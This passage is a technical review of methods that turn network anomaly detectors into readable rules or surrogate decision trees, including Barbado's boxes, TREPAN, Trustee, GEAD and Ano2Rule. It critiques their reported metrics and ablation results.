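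One rule from the 2019 version, for a dataset on cardiovascular disease, covers physically active women who don't smoke or drink. It sets limits on age (44 to 56), height, weight and blood pressure, and fixed values for cholesterol and glucose. It allows systolic blood pressure from 11 to 170. A living patient cannot have a systolic pressure of 11, so the lower limit probably comes from a typing error in a record that the detector accepted. One such record is enough to stretch a box, but an expert who reads the rule can spot the error.

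### How many boxes

Barbado and colleagues used six datasets. Two were Telefónica's, one of hourly calls to a call centre and one of daily summaries from vehicle tracking devices. The table gives the number of rules for normal records with the RBF kernel and K-Means++.

| Dataset | Records | Numerical features | Categorical features | keep_reset | keep | split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic activity, small | 669 | 2 | 0 | 21 | 100 | 14 |
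| Seismic activity, larger | 1,705 | 7 | 2 | 56 | 166 | 53 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 42,000 | 7 | 4 | 354 | 349 | 1,064 |
| Call centre | 2,712 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 26 | 111 |
| Vehicle tracking | 59,844 | 49 | 12 | 552 | 199 | 1,092 |
| US census, 1990 | 1,000,000 | 4 | 2 | 47 | 56 | 276 |

In the 2019 version, normal records needed more rules than flagged ones on five of the six datasets and the same number on the sixth. The researchers had expected normal records to need few boxes, because an RBF kernel tends to gather them into one or more balls. The largest gap was on the cardiovascular data, with 4,754 rules for normal patients and 45 for flagged ones. If the detector flagged about a tenth of the patients, that is one rule for every eight normal patients, which is closer to a list of the data than a summary. In the later version, the number of rules for normal records did not differ significantly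 from the number for flagged records or from the number with a linear kernel.

Barbado and colleagues attribute this to the pruning step, which removes a box only if a single other box contains it, so a box that several others cover together is kept. The difference in shape between the boxes and the ball probably contributes too, because every flagged record in a corner of a box, outside the ball, forces another division.

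The number of rules also depends on where the boxes are divided. K-Means++ splits the normal records without using the position of the flagged record that made the box fail, so it may need many divisions to exclude that record. A decision tree trained on the detector's labels places its cuts where they best separate normal from flagged records. In the 2019 version, such a tree needed fewer rules for normal records than K-Means++ on all six datasets. It needed 171 on the cardiovascular data, and 11 on the small seismic dataset, where K-Means++ needed 89.

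### Four ways to score the rules

Barbado and colleagues measure four qualities of a rule set:

- **Comprehensibility** is the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. For example, "X > 3 AND X < 7 AND Y > 1" has three conditions.
- **Representativeness** is the share of the records in question that at least one rule covers, together with the median share that a single rule covers.
- **Stability** comes from artificial inputs generated close to typical records. One score is the share of these that the rules place in the same class as the typical record, and the other is the share on which the rules agree with the detector.
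- **Diversity** is 1 minus the average overlap between boxes, which the algorithm estimates from their two-dimensional faces. Rules that never overlap score 1.

The second stability score is fidelity on a particular set of inputs. The table below gives median scores across datasets for rules that describe normal records, using the linear kernel and K-Means++.

| Measure | keep_reset | keep | split |
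|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 52 | 60 | 56 |
| Conditions per rule | 17.4 | 18.1 | 17.8 |
| Normal records covered | 93.4% | 52.3% | 99.8% |
| Covered by a single rule | 0.39% | 0.46% | 0.39% |
| Same class as the typical record | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.956 |
| Agreement with the detector | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Diversity | 0.255 | 0.328 | 0.232 |

The rules from "split" cover nearly every normal training record, but they agree with the detector on only 82% of the artificial inputs. Most of the disagreements are probably inputs that the boxes accept and the detector flags, because the rules classify about 96% of the artificial inputs as normal. (Medians from several datasets cannot settle this exactly.)

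The clustering methods agreed with the detector more often than most of the alternatives. For rules that describe flagged records, again with the linear kernel, "split" covered every record with 48 rules and agreed with the detector on 76% of the artificial inputs. RuleFit, which takes rules from an ensemble of trees and weights them in a linear model, covered 88% with about 17 rules but agreed on only 42%. Anchors, which searches for a rule around one input at a time, covered 37% with six non-overlapping rules and agreed on 29%.

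The scores for the plain decision tree are harder to trust. Its rules covered 69% of the flagged records in this comparison, and only 13% of the normal records with the RBF kernel. Barbado and colleagues used the default settings of scikit-learn, a standard software library, which let a tree grow until each leaf contains a single class. Rules taken from such leaves should pass the purity check and cover almost all the training records. The conversion of leaves to rules, or the filtering afterwards, probably discarded valid rules.

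Barbado and colleagues also combine the measures into one number. They add the scores for representativeness, stability and diversity, then divide by a score for the number and length of the rules. For normal records and the RBF kernel, "keep_reset" has the highest median, 13.9, against 8.7 for the decision tree. This difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.75), nor are any of the others in their comparison of "keep_reset" with the rival methods. With six datasets at most, only very large differences could be significant. The combined number also depends heavily on details of the calculation, since another version of the paper gives 45.2 for "keep_reset" with the same rule counts.

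### When the detector flags nothing

The method can correct a box only if the detector has flagged some of its own training data. Suppose hour G is missing from the call-centre records but the detector is unchanged. The first box, with 100 to 900 calls and 10 to 90 operators, then passes the check and becomes the only rule. If an hour with 800 calls and 20 operators occurs later, the detector flags it but the rule classifies it as normal.

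The experiments could not expose this problem, because ν = 0.1 allowed the detector to flag up to 4,200 of the 42,000 patients and 100,000 of the million census records. Detectors in network security often flag far less of their training data, and *Kitsune* flags none. With no flagged records, "keep_reset" would stop at one box and "split" at two, the number of clusters each starts with. If there are categorical features, the same happens within each combination of their values.

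Such a result would score extremely well on the four measures. A single box is easy to read, covers all the normal records and overlaps with nothing. It also passes the purity check automatically, because there are no flagged records for it to contain. Only agreement with the detector could reveal the problem, but Barbado and colleagues measure it close to typical records, where the detector and the box will usually both classify a record as normal.

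Even when some records are flagged, they are not always enough, because each one corrects only the boxes that contain it. If the flagged records in a network dataset are all unusually long connections, they may not help exclude a flood of very short ones. An operator could lower the detector's threshold during extraction to flag more records, but the rules would then imitate a stricter detector than the one in use. Barbado and colleagues already run the detector on invented inputs to score their rules, but they don't use the results to correct the boxes.

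Li and colleagues criticised this older extractor for depending on flagged records, and it scores poorly as a baseline in later papers. Their own method also uses one box per group of normal records but does not need flagged ones. It uses the detector's scores, which can differ even among records the detector accepts, to form the groups, then queries the detector outside each box to search for the boundary.

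## One decision tree in place of the detector: Trustee and GEAD

In the 2019 experiments by Barbado and colleagues, decision trees needed fewer rules than clustering. A tree also assigns a label to every input, because its leaves cover the whole feature space. Researchers have fitted trees to neural networks since the 1990s, but mostly to classifiers, which learn from examples of every class. When a detector is trained on normal data, the training set lacks examples of anomalies, so the tree learner has far less information to learn from.

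### Extra samples deep in the tree

An ordinary tree learner runs short of data as the tree grows. After four even splits, 1,000 training records leave about 60 in each node, so the learner chooses the lower splits on thin evidence. In 1995, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, got around this with an algorithm called TREPAN. A trained network can label any input, so the algorithm can make up as many examples as each node needs. It works as follows:

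1. Label the training records with the network's answers.
2. Find the leaf where a split could raise fidelity most, by multiplying the share of inputs that reach each leaf by the share of those on which tree and network disagree.
3. Make up inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to that leaf, until it has at least 1,000 examples, and query the network for their labels.
4. Choose the split that best separates the labels.
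5. Repeat from step 2 until the leaves almost certainly contain one class each, or the tree has 15 splits.

A split in TREPAN can be an "m-of-n" test, such as "at least two of these three conditions hold". These tests keep the tree small, but they mean that a leaf is not always a single box.

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard learner that fits a tree directly to the true labels.

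| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The trees that imitated the network were more accurate than those fitted to the true labels on all four datasets, although the difference was not significant on the promoter data. They were also smaller. On the protein-coding data, TREPAN used 10 splits on average and C4.5 used 155.

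TREPAN draws each feature separately from its distribution in the training data, which loses any relation between features. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) instead fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions, so that made-up inputs fall roughly where the real clusters are. Features are still independent within each Gaussian, so the algorithm can easily sample inside a node by cutting off each feature's bell curve at the node's limits. An older method, "born-again" trees, draws from the whole distribution and discards whatever falls outside the node, which leaves few examples at the deeper levels.

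At each node, the algorithm chooses the cut that most reduces the Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed the answers are. For two possible answers with shares p and 1 − p, the impurity is 2p(1 − p). It is 0 if all the answers are the same and 0.5 if they are evenly divided. The gain from a cut is the node's impurity minus the average impurity of the two parts, weighted by their size. If no cut has a positive gain, the algorithm stops.

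Bastani and colleagues proved that, as the number of samples grows, the extracted tree converges to the one the same greedy procedure would build from unlimited data. This makes the tree more stable, but a small tree can still be a poor copy of the model. In a test with 2,000 samples, two extracted trees had the same split at 52% of their nodes on average, compared with 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000 samples, the figures were 67% and 25%. On every dataset, the extracted trees also had higher fidelity than trees built by CART, another standard learner, from the model's outputs on the training records. For a neural network that diagnosed skin diseases, fidelity was 0.997 for the extracted tree and 0.964 for CART.

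Even a very small tree can expose a faulty model. In a shorter paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), the same researchers trained random forests to predict whether breast cancer would recur within 24 months, and wrongly included the time to recurrence among the features. They extracted ten trees of seven nodes each. The invalid feature appeared in all ten, and at the top of six.

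### How Trustee chooses its tree

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, developed Trustee to help network operators check whether a model relies on accidents in its training data. It needs only the model's answers and a dataset, normally the one used for training:

1. Label every record with the model's answer.
2. Draw a random sample of the records and divide it into a training part and a test part.
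3. Fit a CART tree to the training part.
4. Find the test records on which the tree and the model disagree, and add copies of them to the dataset with the model's answers.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
6. Prune this tree to the k branches that classify the most records.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6, and return the pruned tree that agrees most often with the others.

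Jacobs and colleagues suggest starting with samples of 30%, ten candidate trees, 50 rounds of fitting for each candidate, and ten branches. With these settings, Trustee fits 500 trees to produce the final tree.

Trustee uses only existing records, and step 4 gives the difficult ones more weight in later rounds. This technique comes from imitation learning, in which a student model trains on an expert's corrections. In an experiment with large trees of up to 1,491 nodes, the reweighting made the trees about 20% smaller and raised fidelity by 2 to 3%. It made no difference in two cases where the trees had fewer than 50 nodes.

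The last step guards against an unlucky sample. When Jacobs and colleagues ran the procedure 50 times without this step, most trees agreed closely, but a few matched the others on only about 80% of inputs.

For classifiers, they measure fidelity by the F1 score, which combines the share of the tree's positive predictions that match the model's with the share of the model's positive predictions that the tree reproduces. For models that predict a number, they use R².

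### What the trees revealed about traffic models

One neural network examined with Trustee distinguishes VPN connections from other traffic. Its developers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. The network reads 784 bytes from each session, but Trustee produced a tree with only three splits, each on a single byte, that matched the network's answer on every test session.

The first split tests whether byte 49 is at most 17. All the non-VPN recordings included Ethernet headers, while about 90% of the VPN recordings did not. Byte 49 was therefore usually the protocol number in the VPN recordings (6 for TCP, 17 for UDP), but part of the sending machine's hardware address in the non-VPN ones. The tree could separate the groups by how researchers had recorded them.

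Jacobs and colleagues then altered the VPN sessions so that the three bytes resembled those of non-VPN sessions. The tree would misclassify all the altered sessions, but the network's score did not change. It fell only when they altered longer stretches.

| Bytes altered | Network's average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

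The tree had perfect fidelity on the original test set but did not fully explain the network, which could use many other header bytes for the same purpose. The tree was useful because it directed the researchers to the headers, but they needed the further experiment to find out how much the network depended on them.

Another case involved a random forest trained on CIC-IDS2017 to recognise several attacks, including Heartbleed, which tricks a server into revealing the contents of its memory. The full decision tree had 899 nodes. Pruned to three branches, it identified every Heartbleed attack by the size of the largest packet the server sent back. When Jacobs and colleagues removed this feature, the total time between the server's packets worked almost as well, because the attacker in the dataset had kept the connection open between messages. The researchers generated 1,000 new attacks that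 closed the connection between messages, and the random forest recognised none of them.

They also applied Trustee to an anomaly detector, *Kitsune*, on a recording of the Mirai attack, in which infected household devices scan a network and flood a target. They trained the tree to predict *Kitsune*'s reconstruction error instead of its yes-or-no answer. The tree reached an R² of 0.99, and 0.94 after pruning to three branches. Both remaining splits test the volume of packets from a device, one over about a minute and the other over 1.5 seconds, which suggested that a slower attack would escape detection. When the researchers spaced out the attack's scanning packets, *Kitsune*'s error fell into the range of ordinary traffic.

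This is good evidence that a small tree can describe an autoencoder's behaviour on a particular attack. But Jacobs and colleagues fitted the tree to 300,000 packets, half of them benign and half anomalous. An operator with only the detector's normal training data would have had no Mirai packets to fit the tree to.

### Two flagged inputs in a thousand

Suppose a detector flags 2 of its 1,000 training records. The share of flagged records is 0.002, so the Gini impurity before any cut is 2 × 0.002 × 0.998 = 0.003992. No cut can gain more than this. With 500 flagged and 500 normal records, a perfect cut would gain 0.5, about 125 times as much. The table shows the gain from several cuts that put both flagged records on the same side.

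| Normal records on the same side as the two flagged ones | Gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003992 |
| 8 | 0.000792 |
| 98 | 0.000072 |
| 498 | 0.000008 |

The last cut gains almost nothing, because a tree with no cuts, which labels every record "normal", already agrees with the detector on 99.8% of the records. It would still be a sensible first step, since it separates out half the normal records.

A learner that takes the best available cut will still split, however small the gain. If one feature separates the two flagged records from the rest, the learner will find it. But the resulting rule describes only those two records, and its threshold is largely arbitrary, because every value between them and the nearest normal record gives the same gain.

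Engineers often limit small splits to prevent overfitting, for example by requiring a minimum gain or a minimum number of records per leaf. Either limit can remove the only split that involves an anomaly. If the detector flags no records, the impurity is zero and the tree remains a single leaf.

Several steps in Trustee make the problem worse. A sample of 300 of the 1,000 records has a 49% chance of missing both flagged records. The copying step helps by giving more weight in later rounds to a flagged record that the tree misclassifies in the test part, but it only adds copies of the same two points. The pruning step ranks branches by how many records they classify, so a branch with two records is likely to be among the first removed. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the smallest branches often reflect overfitting and can be ignored when explaining a model's main decisions, but when the model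 is an anomaly detector, those branches may be the only ones that describe anomalies. The researchers do note that uniform sampling assumes balanced data, and they recommend correcting any imbalance beforehand.

Making up inputs, as the earlier algorithms do, solves only part of the problem. In the diagonal band example, the detector accepts an input if its two features differ by at most 0.05. TREPAN draws each feature separately, so if the training records lie evenly along the diagonal, its made-up inputs fill the whole square. The detector flags about 90% of these, which gives the tree many anomalies to learn from. But almost all the made-up values stay within the range of the training data. If normal packets range from 400 to 600 bytes and the detector flags everything above 900, TREPAN will not find that limit.

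The Gaussian mixture does no better here. If packet sizes are uniform between 400 and 600 bytes, a single Gaussian fitted to them has a standard deviation of about 58, so it will almost never generate a 900-byte packet, which is nearly seven standard deviations from the mean. The mixture may also produce fewer anomalies within the range. With enough components, it can follow the diagonal closely, and the detector will then accept most of its samples, leaving the tree few anomalies to learn from.

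A tree fitted to an autoencoder's outputs can also make the opposite error and flag normal traffic as anomalous. In a test by Fu and colleagues on CIC-IDS2017, a Trustee tree flagged more than 60% of the normal traffic. Surrogate trees are still used where a classifier supplies the labels. *UNAD+* (2026), a framework for detecting unknown network attacks, fits one to a random forest classifier.

### Repeating the rare scores

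A simple way to reduce the imbalance is to repeat the unusual records before fitting the rules. Risca, Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus*, present each record to the rule learner

K = ⌈|y − ȳ| / σ⌉

times, where y is its anomaly score, ȳ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores, and the brackets mean rounding up. The formula relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which states that at most 1/t² of any distribution lies t or more standard deviations from the mean. A score far from the mean must therefore be rare, whatever the shape of the distribution.

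In the example with 1,000 records, suppose the 998 normal ones all score 0.1 and the two flagged ones score 0.9. The mean is 0.1016 and the standard deviation is 0.0357. The flagged records lie 22.3 standard deviations from the mean, so the learner receives each of them 23 times and each normal record once. The flagged share rises from 0.2% to 4.4% (46 of 1,044), and the Gini impurity rises from 0.004 to 0.084. A leaf that contains the flagged records is now much more likely to meet a minimum size or gain requirement.

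Risca and colleagues use a rule learner that processes records one at a time and rates each cut by the fraction of the variance in the scores that it removes. A perfect cut therefore gets a rating of 1 however rare the anomalies are. The learner adds a condition only when a statistical test, based on the number of examples so far, shows that the best cut is reliably better than the alternatives. Repeated records help it pass this test sooner, but the test assumes independent examples, so 23 copies of one record make the evidence look stronger than it is.

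They tested the system on electrical readings from a Jacquard loom, an industrial weaving machine. The data had about 260,000 events and three anomalous episodes. The rules imitated a score combined from four detectors, none of them a neural network. This combined score separated anomalous from normal events with an AUC of 99.46, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance, compared with 97.71 for the best single detector. Risca and colleagues report that the surrogate reproduced the main anomaly patterns, but they give no fidelity score and did not test the rules without the repetition. The experiment therefore shows that the method can be part of a working system, but not how much the repetition contributed.

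Repeating records can't add a kind of anomaly that is missing from the data. If the training set contains only normal records, the formula repeats the most unusual of them, so the learner concentrates on the edge of normal behaviour but has no examples from beyond it.

### GEAD and three uses for a detector's rules

In *Rules Refine the Riddle* (2024), Han, Wang and colleagues present GEAD, a method designed specifically for deep anomaly detectors. It converts a detector's knowledge into a set of rules, which they describe as high-fidelity. They argue that most explanation methods for supervised models do not carry over to anomaly detection because the two kinds of model learn differently. They also note that most existing explanations cover individual alerts and don't make clear what the model has learned overall. The group had already worked on interpreting such detectors in *DeepAID* (2021).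 They applied GEAD to detecting network intrusions and anomalies in system logs.

The simplest way to use the detector's rules is to compare them with what experts know. A rule may contain a condition that makes no sense to an expert, such as the test on byte 49 in the VPN tree, or lack one that an expert would expect. Either may reveal a fault in the training data before the detector goes into service. A strange condition may instead be correct and teach the expert something.

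Rules can also show how two detectors differ. In an early example with classifiers, Bastani and colleagues trained ten neural networks to identify the origin of wines. Five had an F1 score of at least 0.955, and the other five scored at most 0.741. The feature "chlorides" appeared near the top of nearly every tree extracted from the poor networks, and of none extracted from the good ones. With anomaly detectors, two sets of boxes can show exactly where the detectors disagree. Suppose one detector's rule accepts mean packet sizes from 400 to 600 bytes, and another's accepts 400 to 900. If the rules are otherwise identical, the detectors disagree only on sizes above 600 and up to 900, and an operator can check which traffic falls in that range.

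The most ambitious use is to combine the detector's knowledge with the experts'. The loom system provides a concrete case. Engineers reviewed the extracted rules, removed those that merely described known operating conditions, and refined the rest. After the first episode, they kept a rule for a collapse in voltage:

IF maximum current > τ_I AND minimum phase voltage < τ_V THEN anomalous

Here τ_I is the 99.5th percentile of the maximum current, and τ_V is 85% of the median minimum voltage. The second episode included a different pattern: the current was also high, but the voltage did not drop and the waveform was distorted. The engineers added a rule for this pattern, and the two rules were enough to characterise the third episode. Risca and colleagues found that the edited rules also recovered anomalies that the earlier output had masked.

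Fidelity no longer suits rules that experts have edited in this way, because correcting a mistake copied from the detector lowers it. The loom data contain only three anomalous episodes, so they provide little evidence on the edited rules' TPR and TNR.

Han and colleagues also deployed GEAD in a SCADA system, which operators use to monitor and control industrial equipment such as power grids. One of them works for the State Grid power company in Shanghai. Their software won a prize for research artifacts at the 2024 ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security. The prize is given for usability, functionality and reproducible results, according to Tsinghua University's *Research Team of INSC Wins Distinguished Artifact Award* (2024).

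## A tree followed by a search for the boundary: IC-Tree and Ano2Rule

A tree fitted to a detector's yes-or-no answers has little to learn from if the detector flags only two training records in a thousand. In 2023, Li and colleagues instead used the detector's scores in a two-stage method. A tree first divides the training data into groups by score. A search then queries the detector around each group's box to find how far the box can grow before the detector starts to flag inputs. Li and colleagues published an extended version, Ano2Rule, in 2026.

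The method assumes that normal traffic has several modes, such as a server's web and database traffic. A single box around both would also contain the empty space between them, which the detector may flag. Li and colleagues therefore try to isolate each mode before drawing any boxes.

### Splitting by score

The first stage builds the Interior Clustering Tree (IC-Tree). Here the score f(x) is the detector's estimate of how probable the record x is in normal traffic, so, unlike a reconstruction error, it is lower for more anomalous records. The detector flags x if f(x) is below a threshold φ.

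Like an ordinary tree, the IC-Tree uses the cut that most reduces the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), but p is the detector's mean output over the records at the node rather than the share of them in one class.

As an invented example, take six flows from a server, all of which the detector accepts.

| Flow | Service | Mean packet size (bytes) | Detector's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | database | 120 | 0.68 |
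| B | database | 150 | 0.70 |
| C | database | 180 | 0.72 |
| D | web | 500 | 0.92 |
| E | web | 550 | 0.90 |
| F | web | 600 | 0.88 |

The mean output is 0.80, so the impurity at the root is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A cut between C and D gives a mean of 0.70 and an impurity of 0.42 on the left, and a mean of 0.90 and an impurity of 0.18 on the right. The two impurities average 0.30, so the gain is 0.02. A cut between B and C would gain 0.012, and a cut between D and E would gain 0.008. The tree therefore cuts between C and D, for example at 340 bytes, which separates the two services even though the tree has no labels for them.

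The gain simplifies to 2 · (|Nₗ||Nᵣ|/|N|²) · (pₗ − pᵣ)², where |N| is the number of records at the node, |Nₗ| and |Nᵣ| are the numbers in its left and right parts, and pₗ and pᵣ are the mean outputs of those parts. This is twice the variance reduction that a standard regression tree calculates for the same cut. An IC-Tree therefore makes the same cuts as a regression tree fitted to the detector's scores, and ordinary regression-tree software could build one.

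A node stops splitting when it contains a single record, when all its outputs lie within a small distance ε of each other, or when it reaches a maximum depth τ. With ε = 0.05, the tree in the example stops splitting after one cut, because the outputs on each side differ by at most 0.04.

Li and colleagues justify using scores by arguing that two records from the same mode must have nearly the same probability, but their proof shows only that the other modes add almost nothing to either probability. A record at the centre of a mode can still be far more probable than one at its edge, so the tree may split a single mode. It may also fail to separate different modes. If the detector gave all six flows an output of 0.90, every cut would have zero gain, and both services would share one leaf with a box from 120 to 600 bytes.

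The same thing happens with the diagonal band. An autoencoder that reconstructs every point on the diagonal perfectly gives them all the same score, so splitting them into the staircase of boxes that the band requires does not improve the tree's fit.

### Searching outward from each box

The second stage, Compositional Boundary Exploration, treats each leaf separately:

1. Draw the smallest box that contains all the leaf's training records that the detector accepts.
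2. Choose a feature, and place Nₑ random points on a face of the box that limits this feature.
3. Around each of these points, draw Nₛ more from a bell-shaped distribution, and keep only points outside the face. The wider the box is along a feature, the more the points spread along it.
4. Query the detector about all Nₑ × Nₛ points, and keep the Nₑ points that it considers least likely to be normal.
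5. For each point kept, estimate the slope of the detector's output between this point and the one it came from. Start the next round at the midpoint of the two, moved by a fixed step η along the chosen feature in the direction in which the output falls.
6. Stop when a new point has an output below φ, or after a maximum number of rounds.
7. If the search has crossed the threshold, use the last point's value as the new limit for the feature. If it has not, compare the last output with the output on the face. If the difference is tiny, drop the feature's limit altogether. Otherwise, put the limit where the search ended.

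Step 5 adapts the fast gradient sign method, which fools a neural network by nudging an input in the direction that most increases the network's error. The original method needs the network's gradients, which Li and colleagues approximate from two queries.

For example, if the upper face of the web leaf is at 600 bytes, the detector's real limit is 710, each new point lies 20 bytes beyond the round's starting point, and η is 30, then the first new point is at 620. The detector's output is lower there than at 600, so the search moves outward by η from the midpoint, 610, and starts the second round at 640. The third and fourth rounds start at 680 and 720. The fourth round's new point, at 740, is the first that the detector flags, and the rule becomes "mean packet size at most 740".

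The limit therefore ends up on the anomalous side of the boundary, and the rule accepts flows between 710 and 740 bytes that the detector flags. The last new point that passed was at 700 bytes. Five more queries between 700 and 740, each halving the interval, could narrow it to little more than a byte. The search also relies on the output falling steadily outward. If the output first rises outside the face, step 5 leads back toward the box.

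Dropping a limit makes the rule shorter and keeps irrelevant features out of the explanations. It also extrapolates a long way, because the rule then accepts any value of that feature, while the search has tested only values near the box. A detector whose output hardly changes when a connection lasts a few seconds longer may still flag one that lasts a week.

The finished rule for leaf k is

path conditions ∧ (Hₖ ∨ (c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ c_d)),

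where Hₖ is the original box and the c's are the limits from the search. In words, an input is normal if it reaches the leaf and lies inside either the original box or the extended one.

### What one feature at a time costs and misses

Building the tree takes time proportional to d·n·log n for n records and d features, as with any ordinary tree. Each round of the search takes time proportional to K·d·Nₑ·Nₛ, where K is the number of leaves, Nₑ the number of points per face and Nₛ the number of new points around each of those. With 80 features, eight points per face and 50 new points around each, a round takes 32,000 queries per leaf, or 64,000 if the search covers both faces of every feature. In a test on 4,000 records, rule extraction took about 22 seconds with 20 features and two minutes with 80. Applying the finished rules takes five to seven microseconds per input.

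The amount of computation grows only in proportion to d because the search handles each feature separately. The search therefore cannot describe a boundary that depends on two features jointly. Suppose a leaf contains the stretch of the diagonal band where both features run from 0.4 to 0.6. The smallest box around this stretch is the whole square. The detector flags inputs whose features differ by more than 0.05, and these fill 56% of the square. The search starts at the faces of the box and moves outward, so it never removes these inputs.

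Three quarters of each face already lies outside the band, so the search finds a flagged point almost immediately and barely extends the box. The detector accepts (0.7, 0.7) and flags (0.4, 0.6), but the resulting rule does the opposite.

A second problem comes from step 3, which varies all the features at once. A new point may lie just beyond the box's face for packet size but far outside the box in duration. If the detector flags the point because of its duration, the search still limits packet size to that point's value. This limit is too tight, so the rule will raise false alarms about packets that are only slightly larger than usual.

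The search also never checks the original box for flagged records. Li and colleagues treat this smallest box as free of errors on the training data, but it can contain flagged records, like the hour with 800 calls and 20 operators in the call-centre example. Barbado and colleagues' method would divide such a box, but here it stays whole unless the tree has already put the flagged record in a different leaf. Li and colleagues acknowledge that axis-aligned rules may underfit a very irregular boundary, and they expect the tree to reduce the problem by making each group of records more compact.

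### Results on three traffic datasets

Li and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets of labelled network traffic, using four detectors: an ordinary autoencoder, a variational autoencoder, a one-class support vector machine and an isolation forest. A variational autoencoder encodes each input as a probability distribution instead of a single point. An isolation forest scores a record by how few random cuts separate it from the rest.

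| Dataset | Features | Normal records | Attack records | Types of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 80 | 687,565 | 288,404 | 6 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 80 | 693,004 | 202,556 | 14 |
| TON-IoT | 30 | 309,086 | 893,006 | 9 |

The detectors and the rule extractor had access only to normal records. Every detector separated normal traffic from attacks well, with an AUC of at least 0.973, where 1 is perfect. The table gives the results for the extracted rules.

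| Dataset | Detector | Fidelity | Robustness | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | Autoencoder | 0.984 | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.992 |
| | Variational autoencoder | 0.962 | 0.999 | 0.961 | 0.994 |
| | One-class SVM | 0.928 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Isolation forest | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.984 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Autoencoder | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.977 |
| | Variational autoencoder | 0.896 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.827 |
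| | One-class SVM | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.975 |
| | Isolation forest | 0.995 | 0.929 | 0.999 | 0.958 |
| TON-IoT | Autoencoder | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.985 |
| | Variational autoencoder | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| | One-class SVM | 0.951 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| | Isolation forest | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.972 |

These results are strong for a method that uses no examples of attacks. Fidelity is above 0.95 in ten of the twelve cases, and the rules detect at least 94% of the attacks in every case.

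The weakest case is the variational autoencoder on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where the rules flag about 17.3% of normal traffic. Some of these false alarms may come from the detector itself, whose TNR Li and colleagues do not report. But the rules disagree with the detector on more than 10% of inputs, so the conversion probably added many of them. In their discussion, Li and colleagues give 0.9715 as the lowest TNR and 0.989 as the lowest robustness, but these figures hold only for the other two datasets.

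By contrast, the rules for the one-class SVM on CIC-IDS2017 have a TPR and TNR of 1.00 but a fidelity of only 0.928. If all three figures come from the same test set, the rules classify practically every input correctly, and the disagreements are errors by the detector. The detector would then be wrong on about 7% of inputs, and the rules would be more accurate than the model they approximate.

Li and colleagues do not report how many rules they extracted. They found that a maximum tree depth of 15 worked best. A tree of that depth can have up to 32,768 leaves, although the closely related *Genos* needed fewer than 30 rules on TON-IoT.

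### Noisy training data

Training data are rarely clean, so Li and colleagues replaced up to 10% of theirs with random noise or with attack records mislabelled as normal. The table gives the fidelity under random noise.

| Share of noise | Autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | One-class SVM | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.983 | 0.981 | 0.973 | 0.988 |
| 1% | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.915 | 0.994 |
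| 3% | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.896 | 0.992 |
| 5% | 0.986 | 0.968 | 0.951 | 0.773 |
| 10% | 0.974 | 0.988 | 0.960 | 0.515 |

Noise hardly reduced the fidelity of the rules for the two autoencoders. For the isolation forest, fidelity fell to about one half at 10% noise, probably because stray points stretch the boxes.

With mislabelled attacks, fidelity stayed above 0.99 for all four detectors. Such data may still be harmful, because a detector trained on attacks may learn to accept them, and rules that accept them too would have perfect fidelity. The two halves of the test are also hard to compare. Without noise, the autoencoder's rules have a fidelity of 0.983 in one half and 0.9997 in the other, so the test conditions must have differed. In the half with mislabelled attacks, the figures for 1% and 3% are identical for all four detectors, which may be a copying error.

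### An ablation result that contradicts the rule

To measure what each stage contributes, Li and colleagues removed or replaced one stage at a time and recorded the fidelity.

| Version | CIC-IDS2017 | TON-IoT |
|---|---|---|
| IC-Tree and search | 0.9856 | 0.9840 |
| K-Means with ten clusters, and search | 0.9731 | 0.9802 |
| K-Means with five clusters, and search | 0.9735 | 0.9793 |
| Search only, from a single box | 0.9735 | 0.9784 |
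| IC-Tree and boxes, without the search | 0.9652 | 0.0647 |

On TON-IoT, removing the search apparently reduces fidelity from 98% to 6%. Without the search, the boxes seem to have accepted nearly every input. If the test set consists of all the attacks and the fifth of the normal records that Li and colleagues reserved for testing, 6.47% of its inputs are normal, and rules that accept everything would agree with an accurate detector on exactly this share. Similarly, an older extractor whose rules caught no attacks on TON-IoT had a fidelity of 6.74% for the isolation forest.

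But then the search could not have corrected the boxes. The finished rule accepts any input in the original box or the extended one, so it accepts everything that the original box accepts. If the boxes alone accept nearly all the attacks, the complete method must accept them too, and its fidelity could not be 0.98. Replacing "or" with "and" in the formula would not resolve the contradiction, because the search looks for new limits outside the box.

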